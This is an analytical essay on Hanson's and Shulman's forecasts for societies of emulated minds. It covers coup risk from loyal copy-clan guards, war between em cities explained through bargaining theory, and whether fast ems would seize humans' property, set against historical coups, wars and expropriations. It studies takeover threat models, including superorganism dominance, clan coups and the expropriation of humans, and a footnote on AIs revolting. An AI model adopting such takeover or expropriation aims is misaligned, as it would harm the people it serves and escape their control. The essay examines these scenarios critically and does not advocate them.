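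Shulman cites some evidence that such people already exist. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a machine that destroyed the body and built an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. He acknowledges that this question concerns a person's successors, whereas copies working side by side are more like siblings. He adds that belief in survival may not be necessary. A soldier willing to die for a country might be willing to do so many times over if other copies could carry on the soldier's plans.

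An army, police force and civil service could all consist of copies of one saved state, tested for loyalty and regularly reset in the way Shulman proposes. He suggests that there might be one such copy for each of the other residents. If each copy watched one resident full-time, running at the same speed, the watchers would take up half of the city's hardware. Watching each resident for one hour in a hundred would add only about 1 percent to the hardware needed to run the residents.

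A force like this would make revolt very difficult. Shulman writes that it could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. Its unity could also help one lineage take power everywhere. He thinks superorganisms would make it easier to form a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single authority controlling the whole world. That would increase the danger of rule by ems with terrible values, but reduce the danger that endless competition destroys everything people care about.

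Shulman also proposes a form of world government without rule by a single lineage, in which several superorganisms could enforce a treaty with monitoring teams that include copies from each of them. Every team member would have its own way of warning the outside world if the others cheated. The teams would send only short, public messages and regularly return to saved states, so that no government needed to fear they were spying for its rivals.

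The loyalty tests could show that every copy shares its lineage's aims, but a police force loyal to its own lineage serves the government only while the lineage and the government want the same things. If their aims diverged, the shared loyalty that prevents one officer from defecting would let the whole force defect together.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson thinks Shulman underestimates how hard it is to keep values the same. The parts of one brain share aims more fully than the members of a family do, and a small team shares them more fully than a nation, even though nations at war have a great deal to gain from unity. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, which may change their values. Finding and removing those differences could take a lot of effort, particularly if values are mixed up with everything else a mind does rather than stored separately. Shared values do not guarantee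 coordination either, because those who want the same outcome can still act on conflicting plans.

Using brief copies would also reduce innovation. An organisation would lose what each copy learns, and it would rely on whichever em was best on average across many tasks, though specialists might be better at every one of them. Evolution has already shaped people for loyal teamwork, so Hanson suspects that making them even more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

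Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains more easily. Ems would need enforceable property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to disputes within a clan would take little extra effort. He accepts that copies of the same highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate. He concludes that em organisations might be somewhat larger than today's, but sees no reason to expect one to take over civilisation.

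This reply is strong for the economy as a whole, where learning and variety matter and courts can settle disputes, but weaker for armed guards. A guard who forgets yesterday's shift may still do the job well. Contracts also need an enforcer, and if a single clan supplies the police, nobody else can hold that clan to its contract. To seize a city, a clan needs enough agreement among its copies in a few important posts, perhaps for only an hour or two, rather than values shared across a civilisation or for very long.

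### Stronger rulers and shifting coalitions

Hanson expects strong central rule to be easier among ems, partly because rulers could run faster than their subjects and give sensitive posts to trusted spurs. A ruler one speed class above the plotters would have about eight hours to think for every hour they spent planning.

Rulers could use what Hanson calls a safe to reassure citizens without revealing secrets. Suppose a ruler wants emergency powers because of a threat that must stay secret. A spur of the ruler and a spur of a sceptical citizen enter a sealed system, where the ruler's spur explains everything. The system then reveals only whether the citizen's spur agrees. The citizen learns what a copy of itself concluded from the evidence, but still has to trust whoever built the safe.

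Hanson expects ems to agree to spend some time in simulations that they cannot tell from real life. An em would therefore suspect a test in any unusual situation, such as being invited to help overthrow the government. He thinks this would make ems especially loyal at such moments. Finding out how many others would join a plot is already dangerous for humans, and it would be more dangerous for ems.

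Strong rulers would still need the support of clans. In Hanson's account, ems trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins, so clans would act together in politics. He thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate both firms and cities, and that lobbying and constant policy changes would be costly. Giving every em one vote would work badly, presumably because clans could gain votes by making more copies. Hanson thinks votes could feasibly be weighted by how fast each em runs, but this would require intrusive monitoring.

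Coalitions can keep shifting because, when three clans with equal votes divide a budget, two of them can always do better by changing the division. For example, if A and B agree to take 50 each from a budget of 100, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer C 50 and keep the other 50. Human politics has the same problem, but millions of separate voters seldom change sides overnight, whereas clans that voted as blocs could do so after one meeting.

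That instability would give clans a motive for coups. A clan that expected to lose its place in the ruling coalition would also expect to lose its posts in the police and army, so its best chance to seize power would be while it still held them.

### What the record of coups shows

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presents one of the main lists of coups that researchers use. The list includes only illegal and open attempts to remove the sitting executive, and an attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The updated list has 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. It covers more than 12,000 years of national history, counting each country's years separately, so there was roughly one attempt per country every 25 years. At the same rate per subjective year, a city of kilo-ems would have an attempt about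 every nine calendar days.

If a coup counts as successful once the plotters have held power for seven days, that definition would need changing for ems. Seven calendar days would feel like about 19 years to a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, and that is longer than many dictators stay in power. If the seven days were measured in the kilo-em's subjective time instead, they would pass in about ten minutes.

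Other lists give different totals. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 472 were successful coups, 408 were failed coups and 281 were conspiracies that were never attempted. That means 54 percent of attempted coups succeeded, or 41 percent if the conspiracies count as failures. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites a database of political leaders that has only about 145 irregular departures of any kind between 1945 and 2015, more than half of them due to coups. These gaps must come mostly from differences in definition, so the rate of one attempt every nine days is only a rough guide.

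The lists all show that coups often succeed, whereas slave revolts almost never did. Selection explains some of the difference, because officers can wait until their chances look good, and an unknown number of plots ended before anyone recorded them. But plotters inside the state also start with weapons, authority and access. Madagascar's President Andry Rajoelina survived weeks of protests until an elite army unit turned against him and removed him in October 2025. It was the country's second successful coup in five attempts, according to Intelpoint's *While Sudan records the highest coup attempts in Africa*.

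The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for his 2014 book *Seizing Power*, argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain, often by broadcasting from the national radio station. Officers watch one another, as Granovetter's rioters do. Officers from a single clan would have far less need to, since each could predict what the others would do.

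### Why rulers divide their guards

Many rulers have tried to prevent coups by dividing their armed forces. Saddam Hussein, for example, had a regular army, a Republican Guard to watch the army, and a Special Republican Guard to protect him from both. Erica De Bruin studied the security forces of 110 countries between 1960 and 2010 and found that coups were less likely to succeed where rulers had set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's command. But these forces did not clearly deter attempts, and creating a new one made an attempt more likely, probably because officers resented the rival force.

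Division can also weaken a state or its army. The Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power* describes what the political scientist Yuhua Wang calls the "sovereign dilemma" of imperial China, in which emperors with strong states had shorter reigns than those with weak ones. Elites deposed five of the 12 emperors of the late Tang dynasty. In Wang's account, an elite united enough to build a strong state was also united enough to remove the emperor. His evidence concerns elites in general, but armies show a similar pattern. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt found in 2011 that countries that had done more to protect themselves against coups fought less effectively in wars between 1967 and 1999.

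An em ruler might try to avoid these costs by recruiting every guard from one thoroughly tested clan. Suppose that each human guard, or each clan of guards, independently has a 5 percent chance of turning against the ruler, and that a force of five clans has equal numbers from each.

| Guard force | Chance that some guards turn | Chance that most guards turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unrelated humans | Almost 100% | Almost zero |
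| 10,000 copies from one clan | 5% | 5% |
| 10,000 copies from five clans | 23% | 0.1% |

The average loyalty is the same in all three forces. The human force always has about 500 disloyal members, who would struggle to find one another. The single clan usually has none, but if it turns, nobody is left to stop it. Five clans would produce more attempts than one, but nearly all would fail for lack of a majority. This is close to what De Bruin found, and it holds only if no clan can win alone. If each clan guarded something indispensable, such as the archives or the power supply, the chance of losing control would be 23 percent, much higher than with a single clan.

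If the same risk arose afresh every subjective decade, a force of kilo-ems from one clan would almost certainly turn on the ruler within a calendar year, which for them lasts 100 subjective decades. With five clans, the yearly risk would be about 11 percent. Shulman's method of resetting guards to a tested state would help a great deal, because the guards would never have a decade to change their minds, and the ruler would in effect face the 5 percent risk only once. But if the test had missed a fault, every copy would share it and each reset would restore it. Guards saved long ago might also find that the ruler they had promised to protect was gone, and that they disliked the new one.

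The five clans might not be independent either. They could share a grievance, such as a cut in guards' pay, or have learned their politics from the same teachers. In the worst case they would all turn against the ruler together, and the risk would be 5 percent again. In *The Future of Inequality*, Hanson expects a few clans to dominate every occupation. If that were true of security work, a ruler might not find five clans that were both good at the job and different enough from one another.

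Mixed forces would also lose some of the easy cooperation that makes a clan useful, because clan members know and trust each other best. A ruler who wanted five clans would have to hire the fifth best as well as the best. Hanson expects favouritism to be a worse problem within clans than it is within families today, so commanders would be tempted to promote members of their own clans and overlook their mistakes. The bargaining between clans that already troubled the city's politics would continue inside its armed forces.

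Rulers would also have to decide which clans to exclude from power. Philip Roessler, who studied African governments, argued in 2011 that rulers often exclude rival ethnic groups because they fear a coup, and that this makes civil war more likely. An em ruler who gave a rival clan posts in the guard would risk an attack from inside the government, while one who kept the clan out would give all its copies the same grievance.

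## War between cities of emulated minds

Hanson expects most ems to live in a few large city-states. He thinks poverty could make war between them more likely, while the advanced age of most ems could make it less likely, because older people tend to prefer peace. Large cities should mean fewer small wars but more big ones. Ems with backups need not fear death, though they would still fear the destruction war brings.

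The forecast size of wars between em cities follows partly from how few cities there would be. In a world of 100 small states, two neighbours can fight while everyone else carries on. If five equal cities held all the ems, a war between any two would put 40 percent of the population at risk. Many quarrels that small neighbouring states might have fought over would instead go to a single city's courts.

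Hanson's other reasons are less secure. In *World Peace, Thanks To Old Men?*, Hanson (2001) cited an estimate that the twentieth century had more war deaths per head than any other in 5,000 years. Earlier centuries were much poorer, so he wondered whether wealth makes war more likely, which is hard to reconcile with the book's view of poverty. He also reported that war seemed to have little to do with population density. In a later post quoted by Econlib (2010), he gave density a bigger role. Foragers found war difficult because their enemies were far away, were hard to find and owned little worth taking, and denser settlement made targets easier to reach. An em city would be very easy to find and would hold most of its people's wealth in one place. But in the same post Hanson says war first increased and then decreased, so density cannot be the whole explanation.

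According to the 2001 article, wars rarely happen between countries when one is much more powerful than the other. This pattern favours peace between em cities, because Hanson expects them to be more unequal than cities are now. A dominant city might get what it wanted by threats alone.

### Why leaders fight when they could bargain

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on one. The first is that leaders know more about their own strength and determination than their rivals do, and have reason to exaggerate both. The second is that even when both sides can see a good deal, they may not trust each other to keep it.

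The first problem might be milder among ems. If the same clans work in every city, a general can ask a copy of the enemy's general how the enemy is likely to react. The answer would reveal more about the enemy's determination than about its hidden weapons. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to conflict between people and AI systems, and expects misjudgments partly because the two would analyse information differently. This would be much less of a problem between ems from the same clan. Goldstein also argues that enemies limit their wars by respecting things they have in common, such as borders and the safety of civilians. Em cities would have borders, and might agree to spare each other's archives.

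The second problem is harder to solve. Powell (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose two cities, A and B, divide a prize worth 100 in each of ten rounds, or 1,000 altogether. A war would give the winner everything that remained and cost each side 20. A has a 50 percent chance of winning in the first round, but only a 20 percent chance from the second round on. If A fights now, it expects

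0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = 480

If A keeps the peace, the most that B can give it in the first round is the whole 100. From then on, B needs to offer only as much as A could expect from fighting over the remaining 900:

0.2 × 900 − 20 = 160

A therefore expects at most 260 from peace. Even if A bargained well enough to keep everything both sides saved by not fighting later, it would get only 300.

B also expects 480 from a war now, so it would promise A 490 to avoid one. To keep that promise, B would have to hand over 390 in the later rounds and keep 510. But by then B could expect 700 from fighting, so it would break its promise. A foresees this and attacks at once, although a peaceful split would have left both cities better off.

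The speed of the shift causes the war. If A's chance of winning fell from 50 to 20 percent in nine equal steps, it would be 47 percent in the second round. A could then expect up to 500 from keeping the peace in the first round, compared with 480 from fighting, and peace would also be better in every later round. With these numbers, A would accept peace in the first round as long as its chance of winning in the second stayed above about 44 percent.

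Concessions can cause the same trouble if they make the other side stronger. Computing hardware would be dangerous for em cities to bargain over, because a city that gave some up would have fewer workers and soldiers in the next dispute.

Ems might be able to make promises believable by giving hostages, as medieval rulers often did when they sent relatives to a rival's court to secure a treaty. The leaders of a rising city could hand over copies of themselves, which the declining city could harm if the leaders broke the agreement. Most ems would dread this, if Hanson is right that they fear having a copy stolen and tortured. The threat would not restrain leaders who considered their copies expendable, and the declining city could also question the copies about the rising city's plans.

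### Fast cities and slow rivals

Power would shift slowly, in subjective time, between two cities of kilo-ems, who think 1,000 times as fast as humans. In the earlier example, two cities start out equal, and the slower-growing one is half the size of its rival after five months. If each city's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined economy, the slower-growing city's chance falls from 50 to 33 percent. Leaders who renegotiated once every subjective year would meet more than 400 times in those months, and the chance would fall by only about 0.04 percentage points between meetings. If the economy doubled every fifteen years, as it does today, and human leaders met once a year, the chance would fall by 0.22 points between meetings.

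More frequent meetings would not keep the peace by themselves. Even if A and B had met ten times during the first round, A would have expected no more than 300 from peace if its chance had still fallen to 20 percent by the end of the round. The incentive to keep the peace depends on how much each side can enjoy before the balance of power changes. The leaders of the slower-growing city might be satisfied with a subjective century of prosperity. If they cared about the whole em era, as ems who expect to live that long may well do, they would have more reason to fight early, because after two calendar years their rival would be about 28 times as large as their own city.

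A slow state facing a fast-growing em city would be in A's position. Suppose the two start out equal and the slow state's economy barely grows. On the same assumption about the chance of winning, the slow state's chance would drop from 50 to 44 percent in ten days and to 20 percent in two months. It could hire fast ems to negotiate for it, but this would not speed up its economic growth. The state would have a strong reason to attack early and very little time to do so. If its leaders took a week to decide, kilo-ems would have 19 subjective years to prepare.

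The arrival of ems could upset the balance between states. Ems need cheap computers, good brain scans and accurate models of brain cells, and Hanson expects the transition to depend on which comes last. If computers come last, people will see ems coming as costs fall. If cell models come last, the change could be sudden and unexpected. Either way, the first cities to support ems would gain an advantage. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that there would be more ems at the start.

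Arms programmes may be a more dangerous cause of shifts in power than economic growth. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that the shifts most likely to cause war come from such programmes, including the development of nuclear weapons. A rival can deter a programme by threatening to attack it, but only if the programme can be detected. Kilo-ems could complete ten subjective years of weapons design in less than four calendar days, although building and testing the weapons would take longer. To detect the design work in time, inspectors would have to be ems of similar speed.

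### What would favour striking first

An advantage in striking first can cause war even if neither side is growing stronger. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that Powell treats this advantage as another rapid shift in power, because a side that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent. They object that such explanations do not show how fighting would solve the problem and therefore cannot explain how wars end.

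Suppose two equal cities are again dividing a prize of 1,000, a war costs each of them 20, and whichever attacks first has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each expects 680 from attacking first, and no division of 1,000 can give both of them that much. In general, a stable division exists only if

p ≤ 0.5 + c/V

where p is the first attacker's chance of winning, c is what a war costs each side, and V is the value of the prize. With a cost of 20, the limit is 52 percent, so even a slight advantage in attacking first rules out a stable peace. With a cost of 300, it is 80 percent. Backups could therefore make war more likely by making it less costly.

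Large cities would have more to lose from war, but they would also be easy targets. Baum warned in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* that if ems lived in a few giant cities, "just a few big bombs" could destroy the entire population. The formula assumes that both sides suffer equally whoever attacks, but an attacker that destroyed its rival's weapons in a surprise attack would escape most of the damage. Cities would therefore want to keep some weapons far away and well hidden so that they could always retaliate. They could store archives the same way. Neither would need to be near the city centre, since only running ems have to avoid signal delays.

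A missile that took 30 minutes to arrive would leave human leaders only minutes to decide, but it would give kilo-ems about three subjective weeks of warning. Em leaders could check whether the alarm was false, consult the other side and, if the network had enough capacity, send recent copies of the population elsewhere. An attack through computer networks would give kilo-ems at most about one subjective minute of warning, and they might not recognise it as an attack.

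The Indian think tank ORF (2026) worries that emulated decision-makers would speed up decisions and raise the risk of escalation. This is most worrying if human rulers are supposed to supervise them, since an exchange of attacks could be over before a human had read the first report. ORF also notes that identical minds on different computers would make it hard to tell who was responsible for an action. A city could claim that a copy of its general had been stolen or was acting alone, and its victim might retaliate against the wrong city.

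### Who would accept the losses

Fear of retaliation deters an attack only if the attackers care about what they would lose. Shulman imagines a conflict between two powers. One is made up of superorganisms, whose members accept deletion for the sake of shared aims, and the other of ems who each want to survive. Either power can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would destroy 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ems who want to survive would therefore face a 90 percent chance of death if their side attacked. Shulman argues that superorganisms would find such losses no worse than an ordinary day's deletions and replacements, since they could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and quickly replace their members.

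Losing hardware would matter even to a superorganism. Its economy would have to double more than three times to grow back to ten times its remaining size. If it doubled every month, that would take over three months, or about 280 subjective years for kilo-ems. A third city that had equaled the attacker before the war and stayed out of it would grow just as fast, so it would remain ten times as large. The attacker might also gain few spoils, because a strike that destroyed the other power completely would leave little except land and raw materials. The attack makes most sense if the victim is the last serious rival. Shulman's example still shows that a threat that would deter ordinary ems might not deter a superorganism.

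Backups make ordinary ems more like superorganisms in this respect. Hanson wrote in 1994 that they would offer near immortality to those who could afford them. If 90 percent of the hardware were gone, everyone with a safe archive could in theory restart at a tenth of their former speed. But the owners of the surviving hardware could charge high rents. Poor ems would have good reason to fear war even if their archives were safe, because many of them might never restart, or might wait a very long time for someone to pay for it.

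### If computers are easy to steal

Taking over a rival's computers would be more profitable than bombing them, because the winner would get the hardware undamaged and could fill it with its own workers almost immediately. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the risks of emulation therefore depend closely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processing time is easy to steal.

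Bargaining theory helps to explain why cities of emulated minds might go to war. A successful theft would destroy almost nothing and the attacker would lose little, so even a small advantage in striking first would be dangerous. Power would also shift suddenly, and perhaps only briefly, whenever a city found a new flaw in its rival's security. The city would have to use the flaw before the rival repaired it, and could not reveal it during negotiations without losing the advantage.

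Eckersley and Sandberg also think the right policy on openness depends on security. If the computers that run ems can be kept secure, publishing the technology seems to make it safer. If determined attackers can always break in, openness may be more dangerous. A plausible reason is that publication lets every city keep up and check the software for flaws, which helps if cities can defend themselves, but gives more groups the means to profit from stolen hardware if they can't. Secrecy would be a weak defence because thieves could steal the technology too, but it might delay some of them.

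They tentatively favour the more hopeful view of security, and so recommend open scientific methods and free software. But researchers would have to decide what to publish before anyone knew which view was right. If they had been too cautious, they could publish later, but they could not take back what they had released.

### Whether wars become fewer but bigger

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, studied wars between 1820 and 1945 and found that the chance of a new war starting stayed constant over time. The number of deaths per war followed a power law, so very large wars were rare, but much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

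*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) describes Clauset's 2018 test of these claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, in which both claims fitted the data. A new war began every 1.9 years on average. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the chance that a war killed at least x people was roughly proportional to x^−0.53, so wars that killed at least 100,000 people were only about 3.4 times as rare as wars that killed at least 10,000.

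The decline in war that many people see since 1945 could be due to chance. Five wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, 62 percent of them contained a period at least as quiet. He estimates that the quiet would have to last about another 100 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change in the risk.

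These results give little support to the forecast of fewer but bigger wars. States, cities and weapons all grew enormously over those 180 years, yet wars did not become clearly rarer or larger. But big wars are so few, and vary so much in size, that a moderate change could easily go undetected.

Later studies did find a change. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled wars of all sizes instead of just the largest, and identified 1950 as the most likely year when wars became less deadly. The date is uncertain, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that 1939 and 1965 were also likely candidates in the same analysis.

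In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel object to Clauset's data. For the period before the First World War, his list includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognised, so it omits many colonial wars and makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. They used a list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, including large civil wars. At the rate before 1950, about 82 wars would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be less than one in 10,000. This is strong evidence that wars became rarer, but it comes mostly from smaller wars. When they counted only wars with more than about 8,000 battle deaths, they could no longer confidently rule out chance.

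Their figures partly match Hanson's forecast. The typical war killed more soldiers after 1950 than before, but a smaller share of the world's population. Wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers began about once every 33 years in the nineteenth century and once every 15 years after 1950, while wars overall became about half as common. But this comparison includes only seven very large wars. Both very large wars and wars overall were rarer after 1950 than in the first half of the twentieth century.

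### How wars grow, and how often they might start

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied how deaths changed from year to year within wars between 1946 and 2008. The largest wars had usually escalated, rather than starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. Each further year of a war brought about a 10 percent chance that the yearly death toll would roughly double, and a 1 percent chance that it would increase at least tenfold. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, but wars between states showed no such tendency. The evidence for wars between states is thin, because only 18 in the data lasted more than a year.

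Human states usually need months to recruit and train soldiers and convert factories. An em city could escalate much faster by pausing civilian workers and running copies of trained soldiers on the civilians' hardware. It might commit most of its hardware within hours, but it could not keep escalating for long without more. If escalation ran on subjective time, a war of one calendar week between kilo-em cities would last 19 subjective years, and the chance of at least one tenfold escalation would be about 17 percent.

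How often such wars would start depends on what determines the number of wars. Suppose that a world of 100 states has one new war every 1.9 years, and that five kilo-em cities replace those states.

| What the number of wars is proportional to | Subjective years between wars | Calendar time between wars |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the world total stays the same | 1.9 | 17 hours |
| The number of states | 38 | 14 days |
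| The number of pairs of states | 945 | 11 months |

Clauset warns against assuming that each pair of states has the same independent chance of war, so the last row could be far too optimistic. The first row is hard to believe for wars fought with physical weapons, because cities could not rebuild and rearm every 17 hours. Wars fought entirely through computers could come much closer to that pace.

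## Whether fast minds would seize the property of humans and retirees

An em city could enrich itself by seizing the property of humans and retired ems instead of attacking another city. These two groups would own much of the world's wealth but could not defend it. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that biological humans could own most of the em world for a while, and so decide how to spend its spare resources. Retired ems would live on savings. Neither group would do much work, and working ems would make up most of the police, judges and soldiers who protected their property.

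How much ems could gain by seizing the property of humans and retirees depends on when they seized it. Hanson expects humans' share of all wealth to fall even as the total they own rises fast. Suppose humans start with 90 percent of all wealth and the economy doubles every month, but humans spend so much of their income that their own wealth doubles only every two months. Their share would then halve every two months.

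| Calendar months | Subjective years for a kilo-em | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all wealth | Increase in ems' wealth if they took it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 times | 90% | 900% |
| 3 | 250 | 2.8 times | 32% | 47% |
| 6 | 500 | 8 times | 11% | 13% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 64 times | 1.4% | 1.4% |

On these assumptions, ems are most tempted to seize property at the start, when they still remember their human friends, and the temptation is nearly gone a year later. The first few months would be the most dangerous unless ems' goodwill faded faster than the gains from seizure shrank.

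### Why short people do not kill tall people

In his 1994 essay, Hanson asked what would happen if uploads, his word for ems at the time, refused to repay their loans and seized other property by force. He responded by asking what would happen if our children refused to repay their student loans or to pay for Social Security, or if short people killed all the tall people tonight.

Most societies, he argued, contain many groups that could take over if their members coordinated, yet they seldom try. Short people, for example, know that if they killed tall people, blond people might be killed next, and nobody could predict where the killing would stop. They also live among tall people and have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart or have separate cultures. Neighbouring nations have gone to war, ethnic minorities have revolted against governments of other ethnicities,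 and slaves and other segregated classes have rebelled.

He concluded that people should let uploads live and work among them and use the same institutions to lend and trade. He thought banishing uploads to space or the sea could be a mistake, and taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property could be worse. But if voters demanded action, he thought it better to tax uploads and compensate the losers than to ban uploading.

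A one-sentence footnote extends the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt, though the argument only partly applies to them. Such an AI might well fear being the next victim, but friendship with humans would restrain it only if it cared about its friends, as an em presumably would.

A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out a weakness in the comparison with height. No two large groups in any present society are as clearly divided as robots and their human masters would be. Height varies by degrees, so short people would have to agree on who counted as tall, whereas ems would not need to discuss who counted as a biological human. A small clan might still worry that the large clans would rob it next, but less so if everyone expected the seizures to stop with biological humans.

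Retired ems would be safer than humans. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, so most working ems with long careers would expect to retire. That would give them a selfish reason to protect retirees' savings, but not humans' property, since no working em would expect to become a biological human. Many retirees would also have working relatives in their own clans.

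### Shared law and shared friends

By 2009 Hanson was emphasizing law more. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he compared living among robots far more capable than people to choosing a country for retirement. A retiree would look for low prices, likeable people and safety from theft, and would not care much how the locals answered a survey of values. He argued that humans could prosper among such robots if the robots kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves.

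*The Age of Em* similarly argues that humans might be like today's retirees, "who we rarely kill or steal from", as Hanson puts it in a chapter summary. Ems would be more reluctant to rob humans if both relied on the same legal, financial and political systems and if many ems kept human friends. The book therefore recommends mixing em and human institutions.

Shared law protects humans if ems cannot take human property without making their own less secure. A court that cancelled every human's shares might alarm em shareholders too. But a legislature could write an exception for humans, who would have few votes to oppose it. If cities weighted votes by speed, as Hanson thinks feasible, the eight billion humans alive today would have the same voting power as eight million kilo-ems.

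Friendships between humans and fast ems would be harder to keep. A one-minute remark by a human lasts 17 subjective hours for a kilo-em. A clan could run a few members at human speed to stay in touch, but their kilo-em relatives would live 19 years during each week of conversation. Humans would also live away from the em cities. Hanson's scenario therefore includes much of the separation he warned against in 1994, even if nobody imposed it.

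### Whether ems would become a separate people

Caplan expects the ties between ems and humans to break within a few em generations. He wrote in his summary for Econlib that ems would by then have a "radically separate identity" and humans would be "true rentiers", and that conflict between them could plausibly become genocidal. Kilo-ems, which run 1,000 times as fast as humans, would live through three 30-year generations in 33 calendar days.

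Owners are not in danger merely because they do not work. In a later reply on Econlib, Caplan mocked the idea that humans would be marginal, asking whether anyone should feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they do not assemble cars. But those shareholders can call on courts and police that the company's workers do not run.

Separation might take longer than Caplan's three human generations, because copying preserves memories. Unlike an immigrant's grandchild, who may never have seen the old country, every em copied from a scanned adult remembers a human childhood. Employers who restarted early archived copies would keep producing workers with fresh memories of human life. However, an em who had worked for two centuries might feel little connection with its childhood.

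American colonists also shared ancestors, a language and a legal tradition with Britain. They declared independence 169 years after the first settlers reached Jamestown, a period kilo-ems would experience in 62 days. Many planters owed money to British merchants, who were an ocean away and had no vote in Virginia. The peace treaty of 1783 entitled creditors to collect, but Virginia's courts and legislature obstructed them for years. In 1802 the United States settled claims of about £5 million for £600,000. The creditors recovered something because Britain was still a great power and could bargain for them, but humans might have no such protector.

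Shared institutions could plausibly delay a seizure by subjective centuries, or months of calendar time. To protect humans throughout an em era of two calendar years, these institutions would have to last 2,000 subjective years, about as long as the longest-lived state in Ciliberti's list of empires.

### What happened to savers and pensioners

Governments have sometimes honoured debts at great cost to the majority. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain's public debt was about twice its national income, and interest took around half of government spending. A small minority held the bonds, while taxes on everyday goods fell on nearly everyone. The government paid anyway. Many members of Parliament were creditors or had friends who were, and the government expected to borrow again.

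In 1994, Hanson described a similar incentive for ems. Lenders could refuse credit to every copy in a clan if one copy deliberately defaulted. This would work well while humans were the main lenders. But in the example above, ems would own almost nine-tenths of all wealth after six months and could borrow from one another.

In February 1918 the Bolsheviks repudiated the tsarist government's debts, including bonds held by more than a million French savers. The savers lived abroad, had no vote in Russia and had little to offer a government that intended to abolish capitalism. In 1996 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, a tiny fraction of the bonds' original value.

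German savers twice lost almost all their savings, though nobody was targeting them. The government borrowed heavily for the First World War and then printed so much money that by late 1923 one new mark was worth a trillion old ones. A later law restored a quarter of the value of many mortgages, but much less of the government's debt. In 1948 a currency reform left most savers in western Germany with 6.5 new marks for every 100 old ones. Kilo-ems would experience 25 years, the time between the two losses, in nine calendar days.

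Inflation that seemed harmless to ems could also destroy the value of humans' savings. Many central banks now aim for inflation of about 2 percent a year. If an em central bank aimed for 2 percent per subjective year for kilo-ems, prices would rise about fivefold in a calendar month and about 400-million-fold in a calendar year. A human's pension that paid a fixed sum in em money would lose about four-fifths of its value in the first month.

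Today's pensioners are safer than savers were in 1923, but governments have still taken pension savings. Argentina took over its private pension funds in 2008. Hungary pressed nearly all its savers to surrender private pension assets in 2010 and 2011, and Poland took about half the assets in its private funds in 2014. All three offered savers claims on a state pension in exchange. Pensioners can usually rely on their votes, on workers who expect to grow old, and on children who care about them. Retired ems would have rough equivalents of the last two. Biological humans would have very few votes, and no working em would expect to become one.

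### Wealthy minorities and colonised peoples

The persecution of German Jews is hard to reconcile with Hanson's confidence in integration. About half a million Jews lived in Germany in 1933, less than 1 percent of the population, and many had non-Jewish colleagues, friends and spouses. By the end of 1938 the Nazi government had driven them out of most of the economy, forced many owners to sell their businesses cheaply, and demanded a collective payment of a billion marks. Ordinary tax offices, banks and notaries carried out much of this. Most non-Jewish owners did not conclude that they would be next. Kilo-ems, which run a thousand times faster than humans, would experience six years in about two calendar days.

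Being useful has not reliably protected minorities either. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) cites the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. The Inquisition took all of its victims' assets and spent the money on finding more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese, because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. The policy damaged the whole country's commerce, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it.

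Many of these merchants descended from Jews whom the Portuguese king had forced to become Christians in 1497. The law distinguished "New Christians" from old ones until 1773, although the two groups had officially shared a religion for 276 years. Kilo-ems would experience 276 years in about 100 calendar days.

Uganda's Asian minority made up about 1 percent of the population and ran much of the country's commerce. In August 1972 the dictator Idi Amin gave most of them 90 days to leave, and his government handed their shops and houses to others. The economy suffered badly. A later government invited them back and returned some of their property.

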